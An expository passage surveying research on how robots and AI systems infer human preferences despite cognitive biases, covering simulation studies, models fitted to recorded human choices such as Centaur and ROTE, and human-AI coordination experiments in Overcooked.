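*Towards learning-based planning* (2024) explains that pedestrians and cyclists in nuPlan do not react to the self-driving car because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". The simulated pedestrians repeat their recorded walk whatever the car does, so the tests include nobody who steps back onto the kerb for it or hurries across in front of it.

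## Simulation studies: inferring preferences from people with known biases

Researchers can check what a robot infers about a simulated person against the reward function they gave that person. With a real person, they would have to ask what the person wants, and the biases that distort the person's behaviour may also distort their answers. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, add that researchers can't choose which biases a participant has, and that people have several at once. In a simulation, researchers can give a person a single bias and set its strength.

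### One equation, several biases

Chan and colleagues build their artificial people from the Bellman equation, the standard way to work out the best action when one decision leads to another:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the equation adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next situation s′, discounted by γ, and averages this sum over the situations that might come next. A rational person picks the action with the highest average. Each bias alters one part of the equation.

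Suppose a walker can take a safe path worth 2 or an icy shortcut. The shortcut has a 70% chance of saving time worth 10 and a 30% chance of causing a fall, worth −20 one step later. If γ is 1, the shortcut is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so a rational walker takes the safe path. The table shows how walkers with different biases evaluate the two options.

| Bias | Change to the equation | Value of shortcut | Value of safe path |
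|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 |
| Noise (β = 1) | A softer maximum; actions have probability proportional to exp(β × value) | 1 (taken 27% of the time) | 2 |
| Optimism (ω = 0.1) | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescale | 9.4 | 2 |
| Illusion of control (n = 2) | Raise each outcome's probability to the power n, then rescale | 5.3 | 2 |
| Loss aversion (c = 2) | A gain of x counts as log(1 + x), a loss of x as −c × log(1 + x) | −0.15 | 1.1 |
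| Short-sightedness (γ = 0.5) | Lower γ | 4 | 2 |

Chan and colleagues model a second kind of short-sightedness, in which people count the next h steps in full and ignore everything after them. They also model two other biases, hyperbolic discounting and a tendency to judge an experience by its best moment.

Optimism, the illusion of control and short-sightedness all make this walker cross the ice. A robot that assumes the walker is rational would conclude that their penalty for a fall is less than 17, because otherwise the safe path would have been better. It might then lead them over ice that they would avoid if they judged the risk correctly.

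### What a wrong model costs

Chan and colleagues tested inference in 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two randomly chosen states. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible sizes, so there were 4³ = 64 possible reward functions. The robot watched 3, 15 or 30 moves and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of its errors came from approximation.

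They scored the robot by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. A robot that has learned nothing gives the true function a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16, and one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0. Log loss can also rise above its starting value. For the robot that misread a drifting hand, it rose from 0.69 before the first reach to 2.1 after six reaches towards A and four towards B.

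In the random problems, when the robot treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy, with β at 10, it also would sometimes have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior. In a small grid world, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one farther away. The robot assumes that they compared the two and concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller.

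A robot doesn't need to know a bias exactly to avoid this. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noise. Even a robot that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, a low γ and a fixed horizon, did better than one that assumed noise. These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that even a slightly wrong discount factor rules out any useful guarantee. The proof concerns the worst case among all possible reward functions, while the simulations average over 64 candidates that include the true one.

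### Why a biased person can reveal more

When the robot knew the person's bias exactly and saw 30 moves, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which people revealed more about their preferences than rational people did. Chan and colleagues had expected rational people's preferences to be the easiest to infer. Strong optimists (ω = 3.16) revealed the most, followed by people with n = 0.1 in the illusion-of-control formula. That setting produces the opposite illusion, because a power this low makes likely and unlikely outcomes seem almost equally probable.

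A robot can tell two reward functions apart only if they lead to different behaviour, and rational people often behave the same way under many different reward functions. In one of the grid worlds, a rational person standing near a hole steps away from it whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, so a robot that knows the person is optimistic can infer which reward is larger.

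Chan and colleagues prove that the difference can be as large as possible. Suppose one action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and the other gives none. A rational person always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about the size of θ. A Boltzmann-rational person with β at 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so the robot can infer θ from the frequency. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rely on the same fact to infer values from someone who is still learning. The proof assumes that the robot knows these frequencies exactly. But a person errs about once in 400 choices if θ is 6 and once in 1,100 if it is 7, so a robot would have to watch thousands of choices to tell the two apart.

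In one driving simulation, a driver wants to move into the right lane, where two slower cars are travelling. The robot knows how far ahead the driver plans and what they care about, except for the weight they give to keeping up speed. It starts with four possible values for this weight, all equally likely. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if the weight is low enough, but otherwise goes off the road to overtake the front car.

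| Steps the driver plans ahead | Weights that the robot can tell apart | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Two low from two high | 0.690 |
| 5 | Three lower from the highest | 0.824 |
| 7 | None | 1.383 |

The middle column is inferred from the log losses, which match these groupings almost exactly. For example, with a planning horizon of three steps, the robot is left with two equally likely weights, which would give a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. With seven steps, it still has all four, which would give ln 4, or 1.386.

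The short-sighted driver reveals more but drives worse. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would be a bad idea on a real road. The extra information is also useless in this merge, because a far-sighted driver would do the same thing with any of the four weights. It becomes useful when the robot has to act in a different situation, and Chan and colleagues construct a case where the right action depends on exactly what the rational person's behaviour did not reveal. Each step in the simulation lasts a tenth of a second, so even the driver who plans seven steps ahead looks less than a second into the future.

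### Learning the bias from behaviour

These benefits depend on someone telling the robot which bias a person has. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have the robot learn the bias. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they misjudged how long the work would take. A robot that attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting instead may infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that they can write it again.

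Behaviour alone can't reveal both a bias and a reward, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This doesn't rule out a person who consistently pursues the opposite of what they want. The researchers therefore also assumed either that the robot had already watched the person in some tasks where it knew the reward, or that the person was close to optimal.

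The robot modelled the person with a neural network that imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation but has adjustable details. If the robot was given some rewards, it first trained the network to turn those rewards into the observed behaviour. It then held the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the person's behaviour. If the robot was given no rewards, it trained the network on simulated optimal people and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

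The artificial people moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of people:

- optimal planners;
- short-sighted planners;
- people overconfident about where their moves would take them;
- people underconfident about this;
- hyperbolic discounters who didn't foresee that they would give in to temptation;
- hyperbolic discounters who did foresee it and planned around it.

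The simulations included each kind of person with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the maximum reward the robot earned by planning with its inferred reward, averaged over the six kinds of people.

| Robot's model of the person | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, trained on optimal people | 87% | 47% |
| Network, trained on Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% |
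| Network, learned from the person with some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learned from the person with no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-optimal people | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that the robot lost more by using a network than it gained by learning the biases. When people were optimal, the robot achieved 98% of the maximum with an exact calculation and about 87% with a learned network. The first column of the table supports their conclusion, because when people made no random errors, assuming optimality and calculating exactly worked better than learning, even for biased people. The second column suggests the opposite, but that comparison is unfair because the exact calculation did not account for random errors.

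Comparing the second and third rows better shows what the robot gained by learning a bias as well as noise. With noisy people, its average score rose from 85% to 92%. Almost all of this gain came from the two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, where the score rose from about 76% to 99%. For the other kinds of people, it made little difference whether the robot learned their biases or treated them as noise.

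When the robot knew no rewards, it needed the assumption that people are close to optimal. Without the initial training on optimal people, it earned between −4% and 3% of the maximum reward, as one would expect from the impossibility theorem.

More recent work has recovered much of the accuracy lost by using a network. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network to infer a person's reward directly from their behaviour, without learning how the person plans. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the maximum with all twelve kinds of people and matched or beat the earlier method with known rewards in every case. Schwarzer and colleagues suspect that the earlier method lost accuracy by approximating the planner and then working backwards through it. The 2019 shortfall therefore seems to have come from that method and not from learning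 biases as such.

The new method also works when people don't attempt the task. In a simulation, a robot arm had to work out where to put an object when the person only reached towards the spot. On a scale where 0 means the object got no closer to the goal and 1 means it was there throughout, the arm scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 when it had the true reward. Methods that imitate the person scored 0 or less, because copying a gesture doesn't move the object.

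The method needs many examples of behaviour with known rewards. For the gestures, it used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 scored states. In a version of the task with misleading demonstrations, cutting the data to 80 tasks and 100 scored states reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.02. The people in the examples must also behave like the people the robot will later help. With suitable examples, such a method could learn that someone whose hand drifts, and who reaches towards A six times in ten, wants B, but somebody would first have to know which cup each person in the examples wanted.

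Learning one bias for each person or situation may also be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) examines human feedback used to train language models and treats bias as a property of each response. A system that discounts every response in a situation that tends to bias people also discounts the responses of those who avoided the bias.

### Options the person never had

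To use the Boltzmann formula, a robot needs a list of the options the person is choosing from, and it can get that list wrong even if it knows exactly how the person chooses. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

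Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by whether the robot listed too few options, too many, or a partly different set, and by whether the best option on either list was one the person really had.

A walk to work shows why both matter. Someone who prefers short walks knows two routes, of 8 and 10 minutes, and takes the shorter one. The robot initially considers a preference for short walks and a preference for long walks equally likely. Each two minutes changes a route's value by 1, and β is 1. The table shows what the robot infers from different lists of routes. The last column gives the average regret for each kind of error in Freedman and colleagues' own simulations. Regret is how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list.

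| Robot's error | Routes on its list (minutes) | Probability that the person prefers short walks | Average regret in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 10 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Too few options | 8 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Too many, none better than the person's best | 8, 10, 12 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Partly different, none better | 8, 12 | 0.88 | −0.001 |
| Too many, one of them better | 6, 8, 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
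| Partly different, one of them better | 6, 8 | 0.27 | 2.06 |

In the last row, the robot thinks the person turned down a 6-minute walk for an 8-minute one, so it concludes that they like long walks. The inference reverses because the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's list. This can't happen if the list includes everything the person could have done and at least one of those options was worse than their choice. It also can't happen if the person took the best option across both lists.

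Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids with patches of lava, and drew the lists of possible routes at random. The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, so the typical error did no harm. The average of 2.06 comes from a few runs out of 24 with very high regret, and the worst run accounts for half of it. The exact size of the average is therefore not very informative, but the reversals follow from the formula.

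The regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 cancel because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain, provided the person would make the same choice from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This cancellation isn't guaranteed when a designer always forgets the same options.

Freedman and colleagues suggest listing too many options rather than too few, because a long list makes reversals less likely. This resembles the advice to give robots too many reward features rather than too few. But a long list can still mislead the robot if it contains something better that the person never considered. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best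 available route crossed some lava, and the robot badly misjudged what they wanted. The error is easiest to notice when the person chooses something that isn't on the robot's list, and the researchers recommend that the robot then switch to a safe default behaviour.

People overlook options and dangers because their attention is limited. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who notice only some of the objects around them and plan as though the rest weren't there. One driver tended to overlook ice. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning modelled this driver with a bonus for driving over ice and adjustable noise and discounting. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the robot's best-fitting model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

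When the robot instead had the correct model of attention and knew the driver's reward, it could estimate what the driver tended to overlook. Across 1,000 simulated drivers, it recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less well, because hitting a parked car is penalized so heavily that planning outweighs any habit of ignoring them. When simulated drivers were placed in scenes from recorded traffic, 12 minutes of driving each was enough to estimate their biases. Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet had the robot infer the reward and the attention bias together, which is the harder problem that Shah and colleagues faced.

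### Biases that only show under testing

Some biases cannot be detected from a person's choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study someone who repeatedly picks between options and learns which ones work, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose two coffee machines make a good cup 90% and 50% of the time, and the person fails to notice one good cup in five. They will choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the machines made a good cup 72% and 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell these two people apart. In simulations with up to 800 choices, every method they tried was right half the time, no better than chance.

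Confirmation bias is easier to detect. A person with this bias explains away failures of an option they already trust, and does so more often the more they trust it. In one simulation, such people lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased people over 1,000 rounds, because many stayed with an inferior option. An observer who can intervene could test for the bias by making the trusted option fail several times in a row, since an unbiased person soon gives up on it while a biased one keeps choosing it.

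An observer who could make the person keep choosing the option needed 16 rounds to tell the two apart about 95% of the time. If the person chose freely, the observer needed 27 rounds, but unbiased people sat through only about 10 forced failures instead of 16. The test doesn't help with the coffee drinker, who notices every bad cup just as an unbiased person would. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without interfering.

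Biechy and colleagues don't propose using this test on the public. They say 16 forced failures in a row would frustrate people or drive them away, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend developing such tests in low-stakes settings with people who have agreed to take part, using real evidence against what the person believes. The observer would also need to know when the person's trust in an option is correct.

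## Tests on recorded human behaviour: which assumptions improve prediction

Researchers can test a human model on recordings of real people by fitting it to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest, known as *held-out* data. A good score means that the model's inductive bias suits real people, at least in the situations recorded. That bias can come from psychological theory, the assumption that people follow routines, or what a language model has learned about people from text.

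### Psychological theory as a starting point

Psychologists have studied choices between gambles for decades, so these choices are a good way to test whether theory helps a learner. In one classic problem, a person chooses between $0 for certain and a coin flip that wins or loses $100. Both options are worth $0 on average, but most people take the certain one. The learner has to predict what share of people will choose each option in problems it hasn't seen.

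Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, built a theory called BEAST into a neural network before training it on human data. BEAST predicts a choice between two gambles by comparing their average payoffs, adjusting the comparison for four tendencies, and adding random noise. The tendencies are to assume the worst outcome, to treat all outcomes as equally likely, to focus on whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, and to avoid the option more likely to bring immediate regret.

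The method has three steps.

1. Generate about 100,000 new gamble problems and calculate what BEAST predicts for each.
2. Train a network to reproduce those predictions.
3. Continue training on real human choices, in steps small enough for the network to keep most of what it learned from BEAST.

The network's predictions initially match those of the theory, BEAST, and then shift where human choices differ from them. BEAST therefore acts as a prior, expressed as the network's starting weights rather than as a list of probabilities.

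The table shows this network's results on the 2015 contest that Ho and Griffiths describe, which had 90 training problems. The last column is the square root of the error, which is roughly how far the predicted shares were from the real ones.

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, given only the gambles | 0.0739 | 27 |
| Best standard learning method, given only the gambles | 0.0552 | 23 |
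| BEAST | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Contest winner, a variant of BEAST | 0.0088 | 9 |
| Several learning methods, also given BEAST's parts and predictions | 0.0070 | 8 |
| Neural network that started from BEAST | 0.0053 | 7 |

On a larger contest from 2018, an updated BEAST had an error of 0.0070, the winning entry (also by Bourgin and colleagues) 0.0057, and the network that started from BEAST 0.0048. The difference between the winning entry and the network may be partly luck. When the researchers drew samples of 210 problems from a bigger collection, BEAST's error varied a lot between samples.

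They had gathered that collection of 242,879 choices on 13,006 problems themselves. With about 100 problems to learn from, the network that started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for the same network starting from random weights. With about 400, it beat a random forest, a standard learning method, trained on all 10,400 training problems. Its advantage over random weights shrank to 0.0009 with a quarter of the training data and 0.0003 with half. With all of the data, the two errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947. No model could remove all of the remaining error, because only about 16 people answered each problem and another 16 would have answered somewhat differently.

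So the theory improved prediction a great deal with a few hundred problems and hardly at all with ten thousand. This is encouraging for robots, which usually have even fewer observations than the contest offered, but the test favoured the theory. All the gambles came from the family that BEAST was designed for, and nobody has a comparable theory of how people do a task like loading a dishwasher. The network also predicted what share of a group would choose each gamble, whereas a household robot has to predict what one person will do.

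### Ten million choices

A large enough data set might be able to replace theory across many tasks at once. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into a plain-text data set called Psych-101, which covers more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They created a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the preceding text, including the participant's earlier choices.

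The table gives each model's average log loss per human choice (lower is better). The specialised models are ones that psychologists had built for the particular task.

| Held-out data | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar kind of task with a new number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
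| Logical reasoning, a new domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A log loss of 0.44 means giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 means about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The result in the last row is less impressive. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers per question, and if these questions did too, random guessing would have scored 1.61.

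Critics have mostly questioned what Centaur learned. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat specialised models even when it was given no description of the task, but in other tasks it did worse than they did when it wasn't given the record of earlier choices. Neuroscience News describes a related test in which researchers replaced the questions with the instruction "Please choose option A", and Centaur still chose the correct answers to the original questions.

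A robot that works beside someone sees their recent choices, which can help predict the next one because people repeat themselves. But those choices can mislead the robot when the task changes, such as when two cups on the table swap places. A model that mainly continues the earlier pattern may fail to account for the swap, even if its latest input describes it.

A second dispute is whether Centaur still behaves like people when it runs freely, with its own predictions as the history. Binz and colleagues tried this in three tasks and found a good match. In one, a game with two options, Centaur scored 54.1 on average and people 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicts the next choice accurately but generates behaviour that differs systematically from human data. One of the paper's tests was a learning task in which the better option changes partway through.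 The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers, a psychologist, and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very unlike those of people. By contrast, *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes the generated data as often hard to tell from human behaviour.

Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on the task and the statistics compared. The critics' tests matter more for a robot, because to plan ten steps ahead it has to run its human model for ten steps without correction from new observations, and small errors can compound as they did in the driving simulations.

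*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects on principle that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities. Binz and colleagues had shown that in economic games Centaur predicts people's behaviour with 64% accuracy, but that of a statistically matched artificial player with only 35%. This result doesn't answer the objection, because Centaur had been trained on people and not on the artificial player. An engineer may not care whether a predictor explains the mind, but a predictor that could have learned any regularity equally well brings few assumptions about people to situations outside its data.

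*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) repeated the training with fourteen language models of 135 million to 14 billion parameters. Size did not limit how well they predicted behaviour in Psych-101, but larger models did better on data from outside it. A plausible explanation is that even a small model can learn the regularities in the experiments, while the broader knowledge in a large one helps with unfamiliar tasks.

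*Cross-Centaur* (2026) comes closer to what a robot needs because it predicts how a participant will behave in one experiment from how the same participant behaved in another. A household robot faces a similar problem when it has watched someone cook and now has to help them pack a suitcase. In one comparison, Cross-Centaur's log loss was 0.11 lower than Centaur's.

### Routines written as programs

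An observer can predict much everyday behaviour without a theory of choice or millions of examples. For instance, someone at a crossing waits for the green light and then walks, and the observer can predict this without knowing where they are going. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in ROTE, a method that represents a person as a short computer program.

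ROTE works as follows.

1. A language model reads a record of what the person saw and did, and writes 30 short Python programs that could have produced those actions. A program can have internal states, such as "looking for a block" and "carrying a block".
2. Each program receives a prior, which is the probability with which the language model wrote that exact code. Every extra piece of code multiplies this by a number below 1, so short programs tend to have an advantage.
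3. Bayes' rule updates the weights. In each situation, a program names one action, which gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.
4. The language model writes replacements for programs that fit almost none of the observed actions.
5. The programs vote on the next action in proportion to their weights.

With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, a correct prediction has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. If one program fits two more of the person's moves than another, its likelihood is 45², or about 2,000, times as high. This is why ROTE can converge on a routine after 20 moves.

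Jha and colleagues tested it in a small grid world with walls and coloured blocks, and in a household simulator. The table shows the share of actions each method predicted correctly, using the best reported version of each. The last method has a language model propose goals and beliefs, then applies inverse planning, the Bayesian approach from the two-cup example.

| Whose actions | Random guessing | ROTE | Language model asked directly | Language model with inverse planning |
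|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted characters, several moves ahead | 17% | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| Human players, several moves ahead | 17% | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Simulated household agents, next action | 5% | 54% | 33% | 5% |

ROTE also beat behaviour cloning in every setting. Its programs could predict the character's moves on a new grid without further observation, less accurately than before but better than the other methods. Reusing them takes little compute, because predicting another ten moves only requires running the code again.

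The comparison is weak evidence against inverse planning in general. It got every prediction in the table's three settings wrong with two of the three language models, which looks more like a technical failure than the result of a false assumption about people. All three models were small, with 8 to 16 billion parameters.

In the human test, ten people played the grid game, and 25 others watched a player's moves and predicted the next five. Overall, ROTE was as accurate as the observers. It did better than them on repetitive routines such as going up and down, and worse when a player was gathering all the pink blocks in a corner. But Jha and colleagues had asked each player to act out ten routines, such as patrolling along the walls, so the data suited a method that looks for routines. Language models, not people, controlled the household agents, and ROTE had to predict only which of 19 kinds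 of action came next, not which object it involved.

ROTE instructs the language model to assume that a person follows fixed rules and does the same thing whenever the situation and their internal state are the same. Any other variation has to count as noise, so the assumption excludes several kinds of people.

- Someone may really vary between two actions. If a person reaches towards A 60% of the time and towards B 40%, with no pattern, a program has to pick one. After enough reaches, "always A" takes nearly all the weight, and with ε at 0.1 ROTE predicts A with 90% confidence. It also treats B as no more likely than any other action the program didn't name.
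- Someone may be more careful when more is at stake. A Boltzmann-rational person makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, but ε is the same for both.
- Someone may still be learning, so that their rule itself changes.

Python can express all of these, and one program printed in the paper picks its moves at random despite the instructions. The restriction comes from ROTE's instructions and scoring. More structure also made predictions worse where behaviour was less routine. In the household simulator, forcing every program into an explicit list of states cut accuracy from 54% to 44%, and Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

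ROTE's preference for short programs can help it predict a person's next action, but the program it selects doesn't show whether the person likes what they are doing. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that simplicity can't reveal what people want, because ROTE predicts actions without separating wants from habits.

### Asking a language model what people will do

A robot could also use a language model, instead of the programs, to predict what a person will do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using leading models from 2024 and 9,831 of the gamble problems that Bourgin and colleagues had collected.

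When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices between gambles correlated at 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what humans had chosen.

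With step-by-step reasoning, the language models' mean squared error was 0.16 at best. On the full collection, linear regression fitted to human choices had an error of 0.04, and the best network had an error of 0.009. Part of this gap arises because the language models gave one definite answer to each problem, while people were often divided.

The same models did very well at inferring preferences from choices. In an older experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a certain sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, compared with 0.98 for a model that infers preferences by applying Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula.

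GPT-4o therefore resembled a person observing choices more than a person making them. Observers expect near-rational behaviour, as Baker and colleagues found with moving dots, and language models seem to have learned the same expectation. Liu and colleagues suspect this is partly because the models learn from edited text, from which writers have removed their mistakes. A robot that relies on such a model could explain people's behaviour in ways that sound sensible to bystanders and still predict it badly.

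Results for newer models are mixed. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 360 people. In one task, a coin was hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes, and players bet on the box's colour. The models almost always chose the more common colour, while people often didn't when the split was six to four. People also bet cautiously at those odds and raised their bets as the odds improved, while the two reasoning models bet about 90% of what they had regardless of the odds.

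*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models tend to score as more rational, and that models in a group behave more alike than people in a group do. A robot that used such a model as its prior might predict too little variety and too few mistakes in human behaviour.

In the most recent of these studies, which qualifies the trend, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested language models with economic experiments designed to reveal human biases. As the models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs, advanced large models often gave the rational answer. If the predictions these models make about people follow the same pattern, the models would account for a person's dislike of losses but overlook that person's misjudgement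 of the odds.

All three studies tested the models' own choices, not their predictions about people. A model could choose optimally and still predict that people won't. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's own choices and its predictions about people were about equally rational, but none of these later studies checked whether that link holds for newer models.

Training on human choices is a more dependable remedy than waiting for better models. It cut Llama's log loss on new participants from 0.58 to 0.44. Even before that training, Llama nearly matched the specialised psychological models, which scored 0.56, when it was given a participant's earlier choices. A language model seems to predict people poorly in general, but reasonably well when it has a record of their earlier choices.

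### Rational agents built on the spot

A language model can also supply the facts of a situation while a theory-of-mind model does the reasoning about people. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, LIRAS. Inverse planning normally requires an engineer to specify the possible goals, the available actions and their effects for each new setting. In LIRAS, a language model writes these specifications from a verbal description and reads the positions of objects from pictures. A separate program then uses Bayes' rule to infer the person's goals, beliefs and costs, under the assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational.

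The tests used animated figures in grid worlds. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck. In another, an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages. The table shows how strongly each system's inferences correlated with those of human observers.

| What observers inferred | LIRAS | Same written model, but the language model does the inference | OpenAI's o3 |
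|---|---|---|---|
| What the student believes | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| What the student wants | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| How much the astronaut values each package | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| How costly the astronaut finds each terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |

The middle column shows that the benefit comes from combining an explicit assumption of rationality with exact rules for inference. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small language model inside LIRAS, could describe the situation well enough but could not infer the person's mental state from that description.

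LIRAS also responded to changes in the rules. In one maze, a figure collects coloured keys to reach one of four gems, and its first steps suggest gem B. When observers learned that a key could open several doors, they considered gem A almost as likely as B, because the same key would now open every door on the way to A. LIRAS made the same adjustment, while the other systems generally stayed with B. However, o3 did about as well as LIRAS in four of five versions of this game, all except the one with reusable keys.

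LIRAS works only on grids, needs a full list of possible actions, and can't yet handle people who compete. ROTE is scored on how well it predicts what someone does next, while LIRAS is scored on how closely its explanations of a figure's actions match those of observers. Liu and colleagues' results show that a model can be much better at one of these tasks than the other, so LIRAS's high correlations don't mean that it would predict real people's actions well.

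### What a prediction score leaves out

Here too, a model can predict choices well but be wrong about the person's values, as with the boring task. Someone who keeps turning down a coin flip for $12 in favour of a certain $5 may dislike risk or may underestimate their chance of winning. A network trained on the choices predicts the same refusals either way, but a good assistant would respect a dislike of risk and correct a mistake about the odds. Asking observers doesn't settle which explanation is right, because they may share the assumption that the robot is trying to check.

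The recordings also don't show how people respond to a robot's help, because ROTE's human players were alone on the grid and the gamblers chose without an assistant. In the handover simulations, the robot trained with the most lifelike partner performed worst. With a real person, acting on a prediction can also make it false. Suppose ROTE correctly infers the routine "carry the pink blocks to the corner", and a robot starts carrying pink blocks too. The player may then leave that job to the robot and turn to the green blocks, or stop to see what the robot does next, even though the program fitted every recorded move.

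## Experiments with people: assistants trained against different human models

To find out how people respond to a robot's help, researchers have to let people and assistants work together. Many have done this in video games, where they can train an assistant against a chosen human model, pair it with participants and measure how much the team gets done.

### Cooking with a stranger

By 2019, programs had beaten human experts at games such as Go and StarCraft after practising against other programs, often copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether this practice, called *self-play*, also produces good partners. They expected that it would not, because wrongly assuming that the other player is perfect does more harm in cooperation than in competition. Against an opponent, a program that makes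 this assumption might pick a move that guarantees 3 points, and get 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. With a partner, it might pick a move that earns 8 points only if the partner plays perfectly, and get 1 otherwise.

They tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. There were five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collided and one that separated them so that neither could serve soup alone.

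Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and built two clones of human play from separate halves of the data. They trained one agent with the first clone, another with copies of itself, and a third in a group of three agents. In simulation, the self-play agent scored very well with a copy of itself and far worse with the second clone. The second clone's weaker play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained with that same clone did much better alongside it.

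The researchers then recruited 60 participants online. Each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents, for about a minute per kitchen. The agent that had practised with a clone scored significantly higher on average than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the agent from the group (p < 0.01). It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some cases, it and a person outscored two people playing together.

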